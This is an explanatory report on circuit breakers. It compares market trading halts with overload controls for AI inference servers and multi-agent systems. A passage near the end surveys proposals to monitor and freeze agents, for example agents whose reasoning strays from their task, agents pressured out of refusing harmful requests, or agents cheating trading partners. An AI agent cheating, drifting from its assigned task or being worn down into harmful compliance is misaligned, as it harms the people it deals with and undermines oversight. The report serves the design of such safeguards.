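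The main objection to trading halts is that traders may sell early for fear of being locked in. In a 1994 model by Subrahmanyam, investors who need to trade do so earlier, when fewer others are ready to take the opposite side. Prices then move more than they would if trading could not be halted.

In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) describe a market in which two investors disagree about how much a stock will pay at the end of the day, and the optimist borrows from the pessimist to buy more of it. This is fairly safe while the market is open, because the optimist can sell a little each time the price falls. Once the market closes, the optimist can't sell, and the stock might end up worth less than the debt. The optimist therefore has to repay the debt before the market closes, which means selling stock to the pessimist, who values it less and will buy only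 at a lower price.

Without a circuit breaker, the price is an average of the two investors' valuations, weighted by their wealth. In an invented example, the optimist values the stock at $100, and the pessimist, who has a tenth of the wealth, values it at $90. The price is about $99 in an open market but $90 when a halt begins. If the pessimist had half the wealth, the price would drop only from $95 to $90. The halt therefore has a larger effect when pessimists hold less of the wealth, which Chen and colleagues found surprising.

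An optimistic investor who expects a trading halt starts selling before the price reaches the threshold, which makes the price more likely to reach it. Because of this "magnet effect", regulators who choose a threshold using data from before they had a circuit breaker will underestimate how often the market will hit it.

The model leaves out missing buyers and poor information, the problems a halt is meant to solve, so it shows the drawbacks of halts more fully than their benefits. Its market also stays closed until the stock pays out, which is more like a closure for the rest of the day than a 15-minute halt. A borrower has much less to fear during the shorter halt.

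The published version, by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), adds a test on market data. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* reports that the test used E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020 and measured how far the market was from the nearest threshold. As that distance shrank, volatility and trading volume rose and sharp falls became more likely. This fits the magnet effect, but falling markets also become more volatile when losses use up buyers' capital, with or without a breaker. A sharper test would compare falls of 6% before and after April 2013, when the first threshold moved from 10% to 7%. A magnet effect should make such falls more violent under the 7% threshold.

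One proposed remedy is to trigger halts based on volatility instead of the price level. The model in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* also produces a magnet effect, and this change weakens it.

### The five-second pause of 6 May 2010

The most persuasive example of a successful trading halt is the pause at the end of the E-mini's 13-minute fall. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that selling pressure eased and buying interest increased after the pause.

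The fall contained 156 five-second intervals. If the price had been equally likely to turn in any of them, the chance of its turning during the pause would have been below 1%. But the software pauses trading when the price is about to move unusually far. That may also be when a rebound is most likely, which would make a coincidence more likely than the figure suggests. Nobody can observe the same market without the pause to see whether the price would have turned anyway. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, official advisers judged that the pause had worked well but that five seconds could be too short after major news.

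The E-mini trades on only one exchange, so the pause stopped all trading in it. Shares trade on many exchanges, and only the NYSE had a rule that slowed trading in a share when its price moved quickly. Euromoney's *FX comment* describes the regulators' hypothesis that this made matters worse, because orders could still go to other exchanges, where there might be fewer buyers. The market-wide breaker was not triggered that afternoon because the Dow Jones index fell by about 9%, short of the 10% threshold. Under the rules of the time, even a 10% fall would not have triggered a halt after 2:30 p.m.

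### The 1,278 halts of 24 August 2015

Exchanges introduced price bands in response to the 2010 crash. Moise and Flaherty (2017), in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, found that after a pause, prices tended to return to within the earlier band. That suggests the price moves came from a temporary shortage of buyers or sellers, not from news about the company. Most of the 15-second countdowns to a pause ended without one, so a short ban on trades at extreme prices was often enough.

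On 24 August 2015, however, the bands caused 1,278 halts, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* cites an estimate that exchange-traded funds (ETFs) accounted for about 85% of the day's halts. An ETF is a basket of securities that trades like a single share. Dealers keep its price close to the basket's value by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other, so they need to know what its securities are worth.

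Many of those prices were missing that morning. *Equity Market Volatility*, an SEC research note republished by Hedge Fund Alpha, reports that five minutes after trading began, the NYSE had opened only 38% of the S&P 500 companies it lists. Another paper republished by Hedge Fund Alpha adds that many dealers stopped trading ETFs against their baskets because they lacked the data. The volume of ETF orders displayed near the market price was more than 90% below normal. A halt in one fund also removed a price that dealers could use to value or hedge other funds, so halts may have led to more halts.

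Gerig and Murphy's *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* attributes the pauses to a jump in trading volume combined with a withdrawal of buyers and sellers. Funds that normally moved closely with the S&P 500 were more likely to pause, which suggests a common shock caused much of the trouble.

Some pauses ended too soon. One fund of low-volatility shares resumed trading four times in half an hour, and three of those times it stopped again after 15 seconds, the shortest time the rules allow. At the time, other exchanges could resume trading after ten minutes even if the listing exchange had not set a price. According to the Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Thirteenth Amendment* (2017), later changes made every exchange wait for the listing exchange, which can extend the pause until buy and sell orders balance.

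The market-wide halts of March 2020 provided a rough test of extending reopening auctions. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group found that ETFs were less likely to pause again within 30 minutes if their exchange could extend the auction. Part of the difference may arise because exchanges list different funds, but few other studies of halts have any comparison group.

The market-wide breaker did not trigger on 24 August because the index it relied on used out-of-date prices. Shares in the largest S&P 500 fund fell by 8%, but the official index fell by only 5.2% because it still used Friday's closing prices for stocks that had not yet opened on the NYSE. The index provider later switched to prices from all exchanges.

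### Thresholds that were too close together

The American market-wide breaker first stopped trading on 27 October 1997. Its thresholds were set in points, so they shrank as a percentage of the market when share prices rose. The first threshold equalled a 12% fall in 1988 but only a 4.5% fall by October 1997, even though the exchanges had raised it from 250 points to 350. China introduced a breaker in January 2016, after a turbulent 2015, and trading halted at both of its thresholds on the first day.

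| | First threshold | Second threshold | Time from reopening to second threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 27 October 1997 | 4.5%, 30-minute halt | 7.2%, closed for the day | 24 minutes |
| China, 4 January 2016 | 5%, 15-minute halt | 7%, closed for the day | 7 minutes |
| US, four days in March 2020 | 7%, 15-minute halt | 13%, 15-minute halt | Never reached |

Chen and colleagues report that on 7 January the Chinese market again reached both thresholds, and that the session lasted 30 minutes, including the halt. Regulators suspended the circuit breaker the same day.

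The magnet effect may have contributed in both countries, because a second threshold that closed the market for the day was only two or three percentage points away. But thresholds this tight will often close a falling market even without a magnet effect. In March 2020 the S&P 500 fell by more than 7% on four days. If prices had moved the same way under China's thresholds, the American market would have closed early on all four, including one when it recovered to a loss of 5.2%. Chen told Vereckey that thresholds should depend on a market's normal volatility, so China's should have been wider than America's.

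### The four halts of March 2020

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The exchanges and the brokerage industry's self-regulator, FINRA, wrote the official review, with advisers from large trading and investment firms. They concluded that the halts appeared to calm the market without causing harm. All S&P 500 shares reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and quoted prices soon fluctuated less. On the three days with morning halts, the opening and reopening auctions together traded about as many shares as opening auctions had in January, so the halts did not drive traders away.

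The evidence that the halts calmed the market is weaker than it looks. Three of them began within six minutes of the opening, and the first 15 minutes are normally among the most volatile of the day, so prices would probably have settled anyway. Only the 18 March halt came after hours of trading, and the index fell further after it before recovering late in the day.

The MWCB Working Group also found no evidence of a magnet effect. It argued that neither threshold seemed to attract the index, which kept falling after the 7% halts but stopped short of 13%. This argument is mostly irrelevant, because the magnet effect concerns how the market approaches a threshold before a halt. On 16 March there was almost no approach to study, because the index reached the threshold one second after the opening. Better evidence comes from only one day, 11 March, when the index fell by 6.07% and then reversed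 before reaching the threshold.

A more direct test of trading just before halts, by the exchanges' international industry group WFE, found that traders tended to trade less aggressively, the opposite of the magnet effect. This result and the rise in E-mini volume that Chen and colleagues found near the thresholds could both be right, because investors might sell as a halt becomes likely and then hold back in the final moments. The two studies also cover different markets and periods.

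*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports mixed effects. Volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose immediately after trading resumed, but so did trading volume, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. The study uses a difference-in-differences test, which compares a group affected by a rule with an unaffected group. Because a market-wide halt affects every American share at once, the comparison group has to come from other days or other markets.

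Past crashes offer one such comparison. The S&P 500 had fallen at least 7% below its previous close on only 16 days since 1962, including the four in March 2020. On at least eleven of the other twelve days, no market-wide circuit breaker stopped trading. Researchers could compare what happened after the index fell 7% on those days with what happened in March 2020, although trading has changed a great deal since the earlier crashes. Without that kind of evidence, it is hard to rule out Chen's view that the market was working in March 2020 and would probably have been fine without the halts.

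### Margins that do not jump

A halt does not change the constraint that forces people to sell. If lenders raise margins while trading is stopped, more borrowers have to sell when it resumes. An alternative is to set margins high enough in calm times that lenders do not need to raise them in a crisis.

In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's example, the margin is about $23 per share in calm times and $30 after the price falls by $10. Suppose speculators have $900 of capital and hold as many shares as the margin allows.

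| Margin per share | Shares held before the fall | Capital after a $10 fall | Shares they can still hold | Forced sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from $23 to $30 | 39 | $510 | 17 | 22 |
| Always $30 | 30 | $600 | 20 | 10 |

The steady margin cuts the first round of forced sales by more than half but does not eliminate them, because the loss spiral remains. It also limits speculators to 30 shares in calm times instead of 39, so ordinary selling is more likely to push the price below its fundamental value.

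The steady margin may also be too low for a severe crisis. After a $30 fall, the formula gives a margin of about $44 per share. If a lender keeps the margin at $30, the chance that the next loss will exceed it is about 6% instead of 1%. A permanent margin of $44 would avoid this, but speculators could then hold only 20 shares in calm times, about half as many as at $23.

A single lender cannot easily adopt such a policy, because borrowers would go to competitors with lower margins until a crisis came. It also does not protect a single borrower very well, as LTCM's failure suggests. The policy works best as a rule for all lenders.

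### Properties to test in other systems

The more successful halts had several properties in common, and each property suggests a measurement that operators of other shared systems could make.

| Property | Halts with it | Halts without it | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| It covers every place where people can trade the same thing | E-mini 2010, US 2020 | NYSE's slowdown rule, 2010 | Whether total demand falls during a halt or moves elsewhere |
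| Its signal stays accurate under stress | US 2020 | Market-wide breaker, August 2015 | The gap between the signal and an independent measure during an overload |
| Activity resumes only when supply and demand balance | E-mini 2010, ETFs with extendable auctions in 2020 | Some ETFs, August 2015 | The share of halts that another halt soon follows |
| Its threshold is well outside normal fluctuations | US 2020 | US 1997, China 2016 | How often past fluctuations would have crossed the threshold |
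| No long closure follows soon after the first halt | US 2020 | US 1997, China 2016 | Whether activity speeds up near the threshold more than it would without a breaker |

There are too few cases to show which property matters most, especially since the breakers of 1997 and 2016 each lacked two of them. The cause of the fall matters too. In May 2010 the E-mini mainly lacked buyers, and enough of them returned around the time of a five-second pause. In March 2020 the pandemic had given investors reasons to value companies less, and the S&P 500 fell further after every halt. Before relying on halts, an operator should measure how long the missing capacity takes to return after an overload and check that the planned halt is at least that long.

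## Caps, suspension and load shedding in agent services

A trading halt stops everyone at once, but the operator of an AI service can be more selective by admitting fewer sessions, suspending some sessions or refusing some requests. Developers can also limit how their own agents respond to errors. Some controls work well before a service gets stuck but do little afterwards.

### How senders ended the internet's congestion collapses

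In October 1986, the data rate between the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California at Berkeley, 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson, 1988) traced much of the drop to the sending computers' software.

Networked computers divide data into packets, and the receiver acknowledges the packets that arrive. A sender that gets no acknowledgement in time sends the packet again. The usual rule for how long to wait made too little allowance for varying delays. Once a network was more than about 30% loaded, senders began to resend packets that were merely late, and the copies delayed other packets, as in a retry storm.

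Jacobson models the load on a congested network as

Lᵢ = N + γLᵢ₋₁,

where N is new traffic and γ is the share of the previous interval's load that carries over, including repeated packets. This γ is a loop gain. Above one, the queues grow exponentially, so senders have to cut back at least as fast as the queues grow.

The remedy limits each sender's window, the number of packets it may have in transit at once. Under a rule called additive increase, multiplicative decrease (AIMD), the sender halves its window after a timeout and adds one packet per round trip while acknowledgements keep arriving. After a loss, the sender restarts from a window of one packet, which grows quickly to the halved size and slowly after that. The sender also waits longer each time it resends the same packet.

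The increase has to be slow because a network fills up easily but takes a long time to clear. Adding a constant amount also evens out the senders' shares. Suppose two senders have windows of 12 and 4 packets on a link that holds 16. Both halve their windows, to 6 and 2, then add one packet per round trip until the link is full again, at 10 and 6. The next cycle ends at 9 and 7. If they doubled their windows instead, they would return to 12 and 4 every time.

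Jacobson tested AIMD with four computers sending files over one slow link. Under the old rules, about 4,000 of 11,000 packets were repeats, and a quarter of the link's capacity went to waste. With AIMD, only 89 of 8,281 packets were repeats, and the senders used the whole link. Two senders got 8 kilobytes per second each and the other two got 4.5, because the receiving computers ran different software. Jacobson concluded that senders can keep a network from overloading but can't guarantee fair shares, because only the machines where traffic meets have information about everyone's use.

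The senders needed only a signal of congestion and a rule for responding to it, without being told how much capacity there was or what the others were doing. Later methods, starting with TCP Vegas in 1994, also respond to rising delay, which gives an earlier warning than lost packets, according to Systems Approach's *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet*.

### The same rule for agents that share a cache

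*CONCUR* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) applies AIMD to batches of agents on one inference server. The window is the number of agents that may be active. Evicting cached text corresponds to losing a packet, and recomputing it corresponds to resending the packet.

CONCUR adds two agents when less than 20% of the cache memory is in use. It halves the number of agents when more than 50% is in use and the cache hit rate is below 20%. Otherwise it leaves the number unchanged. It pauses agents only between steps, so it never interrupts a call in progress.

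With 256 agents and a 32-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, CONCUR cut the time for the whole batch from 1,480 seconds to 362. With DeepSeek-V3, a much bigger model, the largest reduction was from 3,877 seconds to 2,043. Limiting individual requests instead of agents sometimes slowed the work, and the eight-GPU batch then took 2,049 seconds. Chen and colleagues explain that such a limit doesn't account for how much cached text each agent has. By the time a delayed request runs, the server may have evicted the text it needs.

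The rule's performance depends heavily on its thresholds. On eight GPUs, raising the upper memory threshold from 50% to 80% increased the batch time from 362 seconds to 1,898, and lowering the lower threshold from 20% to 10% increased it to 2,894. Both times are longer than with no control. The hit-rate threshold also doesn't suit every server. On Lu and colleagues' stuck servers, the hit rate levelled off at around 30%, so a threshold of 20% would never have triggered a cut. They raised it to 70% when they tested CONCUR.

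In CONCUR's experiments, no new agents join a batch once it has started, so the congestion ends when enough agents finish. The experiments show that AIMD avoids wasted work, but they don't test whether it can clear congestion on a server that keeps receiving new sessions.

### Random delays, retry budgets and circuit breakers

Clients can help to prevent overloads by spacing out their retries, sending fewer of them or stopping for a while.

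Adding a random delay spreads out retries from clients whose calls failed together, and a wider range of delays spreads them out more. *HiveMind*, a program that manages API calls for a group of agents, doubles the wait after each failure and adds a random extra of up to one base delay. If the base delay is one second, a wait of eight seconds becomes eight to nine. If 100 clients with separate copies of this rule fail at the same moment and have all reached the eight-second wait, they will all retry within the same one-second window.

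| How each client chooses its wait | Period over which the retries arrive | Average rate in that period |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 8 seconds | One instant | All 100 at once |
| 8 seconds plus up to 1 second | 1 second | 100 per second |
| 8 seconds, plus or minus 25% | 4 seconds | 25 per second |
| Anything from 0 to 16 seconds | 16 seconds | About 6 per second |

Mehan and Saluja suggest the 25% version. A server can undo the benefit by telling all refused clients to wait the same time before retrying, because programs such as HiveMind follow that instruction instead of calculating their own delay. Randomizing the delay also doesn't change the number of retries.

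A retry budget caps retries as a share of all requests. Envoy and Linkerd, two programs that handle traffic between services, both support this. With a budget of 20%, a service that normally receives 500 requests per second gets at most 600, even if every request fails. If each request could be attempted three times instead, the service might get 1,500. The load still multiplies when several layers retry, but three layers with 20% budgets send at most 1.73 times the normal load, compared with 27 times for three layers that each allow three attempts.

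The same budget can be safe for one service and too large for another. The server that Alvaro and colleagues simulated handles 10 requests per second and normally receives 9.5, so it could absorb only about 5% more load. Even a 20% budget would raise its load to 11.4 requests per second.

Mehan and Saluja propose an adaptive retry budget that starts at 20%, halves every second while more than 30% of requests fail, and grows again when fewer than 5% do. Overloaded services can also warn their callers. In the worst scenario of their simulation, 54.9% of requests succeeded with this budget, almost as many as without retries. The budget added only 1% to the load, so it did well mainly by allowing very few retries.

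A software circuit breaker stops a client from calling a service that keeps failing. While the breaker is closed, it lets requests through and records how many fail. HiveMind's breaker opens when at least half of the recent requests have failed, with a minimum of 20 requests. It then rejects new requests for ten seconds, so they never reach the provider. After that it is half-open and lets one test request through. The breaker closes if the test succeeds and opens again if it fails.

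Many clients with the same settings can turn this into a cycle. Suppose 500 clients open their breakers together and, ten seconds later, each sends a test request. The server may handle these 500 requests but not yet the full load. If so, all the breakers close, the full load returns and the server fails again. Mehan and Saluja warn that repeated tripping and resetting can make the load oscillate. Clients can reduce this risk by varying their waiting times and restoring their load gradually. HiveMind restores load gradually with AIMD (additive increase, multiplicative decrease), which halves the number of requests it sends at once after each error and then raises that number by half a request at a time.

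Breakers that count only errors also don't detect slow service. A stuck inference server may return correct replies a minute late, and such a breaker counts them as successes if the client waits for them. HiveMind therefore also cuts back when average delay exceeds a target, which is three seconds by default for Anthropic's API.

Most of the evidence for HiveMind comes from tests on a mock API. In tests with ten or more agents, 73% to 100% of the agents failed without HiveMind and at most 18% failed with it. But the agents in these tests gave up at their first error, so the comparison mainly shows the value of retrying. In a test with 11 agents, none failed with all of HiveMind's parts active, seven failed with retries switched off, and one failed with the part containing the circuit breaker switched off. On two real servers running small local models, no agent failed with or without HiveMind.

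### Preventing a stuck server

Client controls can't keep an inference server out of the cache trap if enough sessions arrive, because the trap can occur without retries. The server's operator has to limit how many sessions compete for the cache.

Valse and Jannesari capped the number of sessions the server would admit at once. To set the cap, they measured how much work the server completed with different numbers of sessions and chose the smallest number that reached 95% of the maximum. That number was 20 on their main test server. Each admitted session kept its place until its last call, while the others waited in order of arrival. In all 30 runs with a cap, the server withstood a burst of 200 sessions that had eliminated cache hits in every matching run without one. In the main test, sessions waited an average of about seven to eight minutes for admission.

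The right cap depends on session length. Huang and Liu sent a server short sessions for 30 minutes, then long ones. Caps of 22 and 34 sessions suited the short sessions but let the server collapse after the switch to long ones in all four runs. Caps of 10 and 14 prevented the collapse but made some short sessions wait unnecessarily. The 90th-percentile wait for short sessions ranged from 0.7 to 13 minutes across runs.

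They therefore also tested a token budget, which limits the total text of active sessions instead of their number. It admits sessions until their text would fill 75% of the cache and suspends some if the total grows past 95%. With a cache of 400,000 tokens and sessions that average 21,600, it admits about 14 sessions and suspends some above 17. If the average rises to 30,000 tokens, it admits only ten. In both runs where session length changed, the budget prevented the collapse without making the short sessions wait.

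No server with the token budget collapsed in 12 other runs with bursts or an emptied cache. These runs are weaker evidence than the 30 runs with a session cap, because many of the servers would have survived without the budget. Five of the runs used a burst that had trapped only four of ten unprotected servers, so all five would stay healthy by chance about 8% of the time. Emptying the cache had trapped only one in five unprotected servers, so the three healthy runs with an emptied cache show very little.

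### Freeing a server that is already stuck

Huang and Liu also compared ways to end a collapse. They doubled arrivals for four minutes, waited six more minutes and then switched on one control. Seven sets of arrivals had left the server stuck in every version of the test, so the controls can be compared fairly on those seven.

| Control switched on after the collapse | Servers that recovered | Time to recover |
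|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 7 | |
| Cap on new sessions only | 1 of 7 | More than 20 minutes |
| AIMD based on delay, with suspension | 5 of 7 | 14 to 25 minutes |
| Session cap, with suspension | 7 of 7 | At most 6 minutes |
| Token budget, with suspension | 7 of 7 | Less than 5 minutes |

The two best controls suspend sessions that the server has already admitted. A gateway in front of the server does this by holding back a session's next call until there is room.

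The feedback loop explains why this works better than holding back new sessions. When the controls began, 29 to 48 sessions were competing for a cache with room for about 18. Capping new sessions leaves all of these competing until they finish. Together they had 421 to 831 calls left, and a stuck server completes only about 0.4 calls per second, so finishing would take roughly 18 to 35 minutes.

A suspended session sends no calls, so the server can evict its text from the cache without immediately recomputing it. The remaining sessions then fit in the cache and start getting hits again, which raises the server's output to more than one call per second. A suspended session usually causes one cache miss when it returns, whereas nearly every call on a stuck server is a miss. The runs ended 40 minutes after the controls began, so the cap on new sessions might have freed more servers in a longer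 run.

AIMD was slower because it had to find the right number of sessions by trial. It started at 32 and halved the number when the median reply took more than 15 seconds. Internet senders have to work this way because they have no direct measure of the network's capacity. An inference server reports the size of its cache when it starts, so the operator can calculate a suitable limit.

Valse and Jannesari found a similar contrast between refusing sessions and suspending them. Ten minutes after a burst, they stopped all new arrivals. A ten-minute stop turned away 56 to 59 sessions and left both test servers stuck. An hour-long stop turned away 355 to 378 sessions, and both servers recovered, though cache hits came back only after about 40 minutes. Reducing arrivals without stopping them had left all six test servers stuck.

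A session cap freed all nine stuck servers without refusing anyone, and cache hits returned within three minutes. The researchers removed the cap once the queue had been empty for five minutes, and every server stayed healthy for the remaining 43 to 79 minutes of its run. An operator can therefore use a cap temporarily, although nobody tested what happens if it is lifted while sessions are still waiting.

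Suspension can restore the server's normal capacity but can't raise it. In tests with a larger model, Huang and Liu used the token budget to restore the cache, but about 1.5 sessions arrived per minute and the server completed only 0.7 to 1.3, so the queue kept growing. The operator would have needed to add servers or refuse some sessions.

### BASIN

Lu and colleagues designed BASIN to handle both problems, the overfilled cache and the excess demand. It has four parts:

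- A fixed priority for each session, which depends on its arrival time and the longest text BASIN expects it to reach.
- An admission budget, which lets sessions in only while their expected longest texts fit together in the cache.
- Memory lending, which stores cached text in idle memory on the GPUs that write output.
- Load shedding, which refuses the lowest-priority waiting session if arrivals exceed the server's capacity in the long run and even the first session in line has waited 15 minutes.

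The priority adds one second to a session's arrival time for every 30 tokens of expected text. A session expected to reach 40,000 tokens counts as arriving 22 minutes later than it did, and a 10,000-token session counts as arriving about six minutes later. The shorter session goes first unless it arrives more than about 17 minutes after the longer one.

The hardware tests used a simpler prototype, which served sessions in order of arrival and counted their current text instead of predicting its final length. On four GPUs, arrivals rose to five times the normal rate for 20 minutes. The prototype's goodput was 2.35 to 3.59 times that of a server with extra cache memory but no control over sessions, and 1.20 to 1.70 times that of Continuum, the best existing system, which serves sessions in order and keeps their text during tool calls. With one set of coding tasks, for example, the prototype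 usefully completed 126.7 sessions per hour and Continuum 106.0. On a two-GPU system where something other than the cache ran short first, the two were nearly equal, at 56.7 and 55.3.

The full BASIN design has run only in simulations. In six scenarios, its goodput was 1.20 to 2.05 times that of the best competitor. In a separate test with bursts of different sizes, at least 95% of sessions finished and BASIN refused at most 2.2%.

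The hardware tests also had BASIN running before the burst, so they are evidence of prevention. Lu and colleagues tested recovery only in simulation, by switching BASIN on after the server was stuck. Almost every session eventually finished, but the backlog took 103 to 128 minutes to clear.

This recovery seems to conflict with Huang and Liu's results, because BASIN never formally suspends a session it has admitted. Its priority order probably explains the difference. The server keeps serving the sessions at the front, whose text stays in the cache, while those at the back wait for their next call to be served, much as suspended sessions would. When the researchers removed this order from the server's queues, goodput during recovery fell to 36% of the full design's. Removing the admission budget made almost no difference to recovery.

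### Delay, refused work and unfairness

The main drawback of suspension is delay. Huang and Liu found that, after a collapse, new sessions under the token budget took a median of 11.6 minutes to finish, compared with 3.8 minutes on a healthy server. When they capped only new sessions, 317 of 349 sessions had not finished by the end of the test. In Valse and Jannesari's rescues, each paused session waited six to ten minutes, and the server still lost 45% to 97% of the next hour's goodput. Without the cap, it would have lost at least 99%.

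| Control | Who bears the cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Session cap with suspension | Everyone who waits | The cap becomes too loose when sessions get longer |
| Token budget with suspension | Everyone who waits | The queue keeps growing if demand exceeds capacity |
| Refusing new sessions | Users who arrive during the stop | The server stays stuck if the stop is too short |
| BASIN | Mostly users with long sessions | Poor predictions of session length reduce the gain |

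An overnight coding job can usually wait ten minutes, but an agent with a five-minute deadline may be better served by an immediate refusal, which leaves it time to try another provider. Suspension could also backfire if the agent's program mistakes the silence for a failure and restarts the task, which adds a session. The recovery experiments did not include retries, so this risk is untested.

When sessions wait in order of arrival, one customer's burst of 200 sessions can delay everyone who comes after it. BASIN shortens the wait for short sessions but lengthens it for long ones. In simulation, a stronger preference for short sessions raised goodput by 7% to 33%, but it also raised the 99th-percentile wait by 19% to 43%.

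A gateway handles every session, unlike Jacobson's senders, so it could give each customer a separate share of the cache. That would confine most of the delay to the customer who caused the burst, but it would leave memory idle whenever a customer didn't need its share. None of these experiments divided the cache between customers.

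## Designing circuit breakers for agents with many owners

A provider can suspend sessions on its own servers, but it can't control what agents do after it refuses them. They may all move to a competitor, which sees only a sudden rise in demand. Stopping a cascade from spreading between providers therefore requires rules that several companies accept, or an authority that can impose them.

### Three tiers of common governance

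*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) sorts deployments by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. The Gradient Institute prepared the report for the Australian government, but it is not government policy.

| Tier | What the agents have in common | Who can act | Controls against cascades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organization governs all of them | That organization | Any, including a complete stop |
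| Federated governance | Their owners accept one set of rules | Each owner for its own agents, and whoever runs the shared system | Usage limits, quotas or prices, compulsory delays, shared monitoring, tiered circuit breakers |
| Open environment | No common rules | Each owner, for its own agents only | Caps on the agents' actions and spending, limits on whom they deal with |

By these definitions, a single coding agent can belong to all three tiers. It shares a rate limit with its own company's agents, which is singular governance. It also competes with other customers' agents on the provider's servers under the provider's terms, which is a form of federated governance. If it switches to a rival provider, no common rules cover the move.

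Reid and colleagues argue that voluntary restraint doesn't protect a shared resource, because owners who restrain their agents lose out to those who don't. Limits have to bind everyone, which is possible in the federated tier but not in an open environment. They write that no operator in an open environment can halt a cascade alone, and that no standards body has brought the operators together to arrange a joint halt.

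One suggested control for federated systems is a mandatory delay between an agent's decision and its effect on the market. It is meant for cases such as shopping agents that all switch to the cheapest energy supplier, which then raises its price, so they all switch again. The delay gives people and other agents time to respond. But if every agent waits equally long, they all still switch at once, only later and based on older prices. Random delays would spread out the switching, as they do for retries.

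### What the published proposals specify

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that automated overseers watch markets where agents trade with one another. A second automated layer could place temporary holds on accounts or transactions, and human experts would review only the hardest cases. The paper gives no threshold for placing a hold or rule for ending one.

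The same group's *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) names three possible triggers for a circuit breaker: a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group of agents taking an unusual share of resources, and a high rate of new tools appearing. The response starts with higher fees or rate limits for the fastest agents and can end in a pause of all "non-essential" activity. Full operation resumes once someone has classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. The paper gives no figures for the triggers. It also assumes a controlled market, separated from the open internet, whose operator can see and stop every agent, so the proposal applies to the federated tier and does not solve the problem for the open environment.

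Three papers from 2026 are more specific about individual agents. *AgentCity* (2026) proposes a limit of 40 tool calls per agent per task, and it freezes an agent whose reasoning strays more than two standard deviations from its assigned task. Human adjudicators can change these limits. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) proposes freezing an agent when repeated pressure wears down its refusal of harmful requests. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) describes a simulated market where a regulator warns, fines and finally suspends an agent for three rounds. Penalties ease after two rounds without a violation. Any of four signals counts as a violation:

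- The agent cheats in more than 40% of its trades over five rounds.
- It produces less than half its normal output for three rounds in a row.
- It completes fewer than two trades in five rounds.
- It cheats the same partner at least three times in five rounds.

These triggers mainly detect misbehaving agents, but in a cascade every agent may be behaving sensibly. A shortage of computing capacity could halve an honest agent's output, and the simulated regulator would then punish the agent for a drop it didn't cause. A limit of 40 tool calls would also stop some ordinary work, since one in a hundred coding requests in the TraceLab logs needed 113 or more.

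A rise in transactions is also a poor signal of failure. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, the stuck server completed a fifth fewer calls than the healthy one, so a breaker set to trip only on rapid growth in completed calls would not have tripped.

### Choosing a signal

A good signal for a circuit breaker shows that agents' responses to scarcity are making it worse. For an inference server, the ratio of total text in open sessions to cache size gives early warning. For an ordinary API, the share of requests that repeat earlier ones is more useful. A provider can measure both on its own, although it may miss repeats that have been reworded.

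Failover is harder to detect because the provider that refuses an agent doesn't know where it goes, and the one that receives it may mistake it for an ordinary customer. Reid and colleagues suggest measuring how many agents switch between marketplaces, and the same measurement would work for inference providers if they pooled their records.

Competitors have good reasons to keep such records private, because the data reveal their customers and spare capacity. They could publish only a rough status, such as "room" or "full", but agents might then all rush to the one provider that still has room. A neutral monitor could collect the data and share them only with the providers, but everyone would then have to trust another organization.

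A monitor that checks every minute makes about 526,000 checks a year, so even a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 would cause about five needless halts a year, which may be more than the number of real cascades. Waiting until the signal has lasted several minutes can reduce false alarms, but an overload can grow in that time. Mild measures, such as a limit on retries, can therefore start on weaker evidence than a full pause.

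### What to stop and what to leave running

Where possible, a breaker should stop the reaction that feeds the loop and leave the original work running. That means blocking repeated requests in a retry storm and limiting how many agents may switch providers in a spreading overload. In a cache trap, the breaker should suspend some of the open sessions, because the sessions themselves are the problem.

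A wider pause needs exemptions, but *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev et al.) doesn't define "non-essential" activity. If owners decide for themselves, most will probably call their own work essential. The two-capacity condition limits how much a breaker can exempt. In the earlier example, a server completed 100 tasks an hour when healthy and 40 when stressed, with 70 arriving. If 30 of those 70 are exempt, the backlog shrinks during the pause. If 50 are exempt, the backlog keeps growing even though the pause stops the other 20.

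Stopping an agent partway through a task can also be dangerous. Suppose an agent is replacing a hospital's alarm system and has switched off the old one but not yet started the new one. Pausing it at that point, between two model calls, would leave the hospital with no alarms. The owner could mark such steps as inseparable, and the breaker could let the agent finish them within a time limit. Owners might abuse this too, so the provider would need to cap how much of their work they can mark.

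The pause must also reach any agents the work has been delegated to. If it stops a helper but not the agent that assigned the task, the assigning agent may assume the helper has failed and start another. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want operators to track every delegated subprocess and have a safe procedure for resuming it.

Critical work should be built to survive a provider outage, but a joint halt is worse because it can stop the main provider and the backup together. Providers that halt jointly should therefore keep some capacity open for critical work on at least one of their systems.

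### Published, hidden and staggered thresholds

If owners know when a breaker will trip, they may rush to start sessions before it does. Suppose a provider stops admitting sessions when 90 are open. 80 are open now, and owners plan to start another 20 later in the hour, as earlier ones finish. If 10 of those sessions start early instead, the provider reaches its limit even though the total work hasn't increased. This is the counterpart of the magnet effect in markets.

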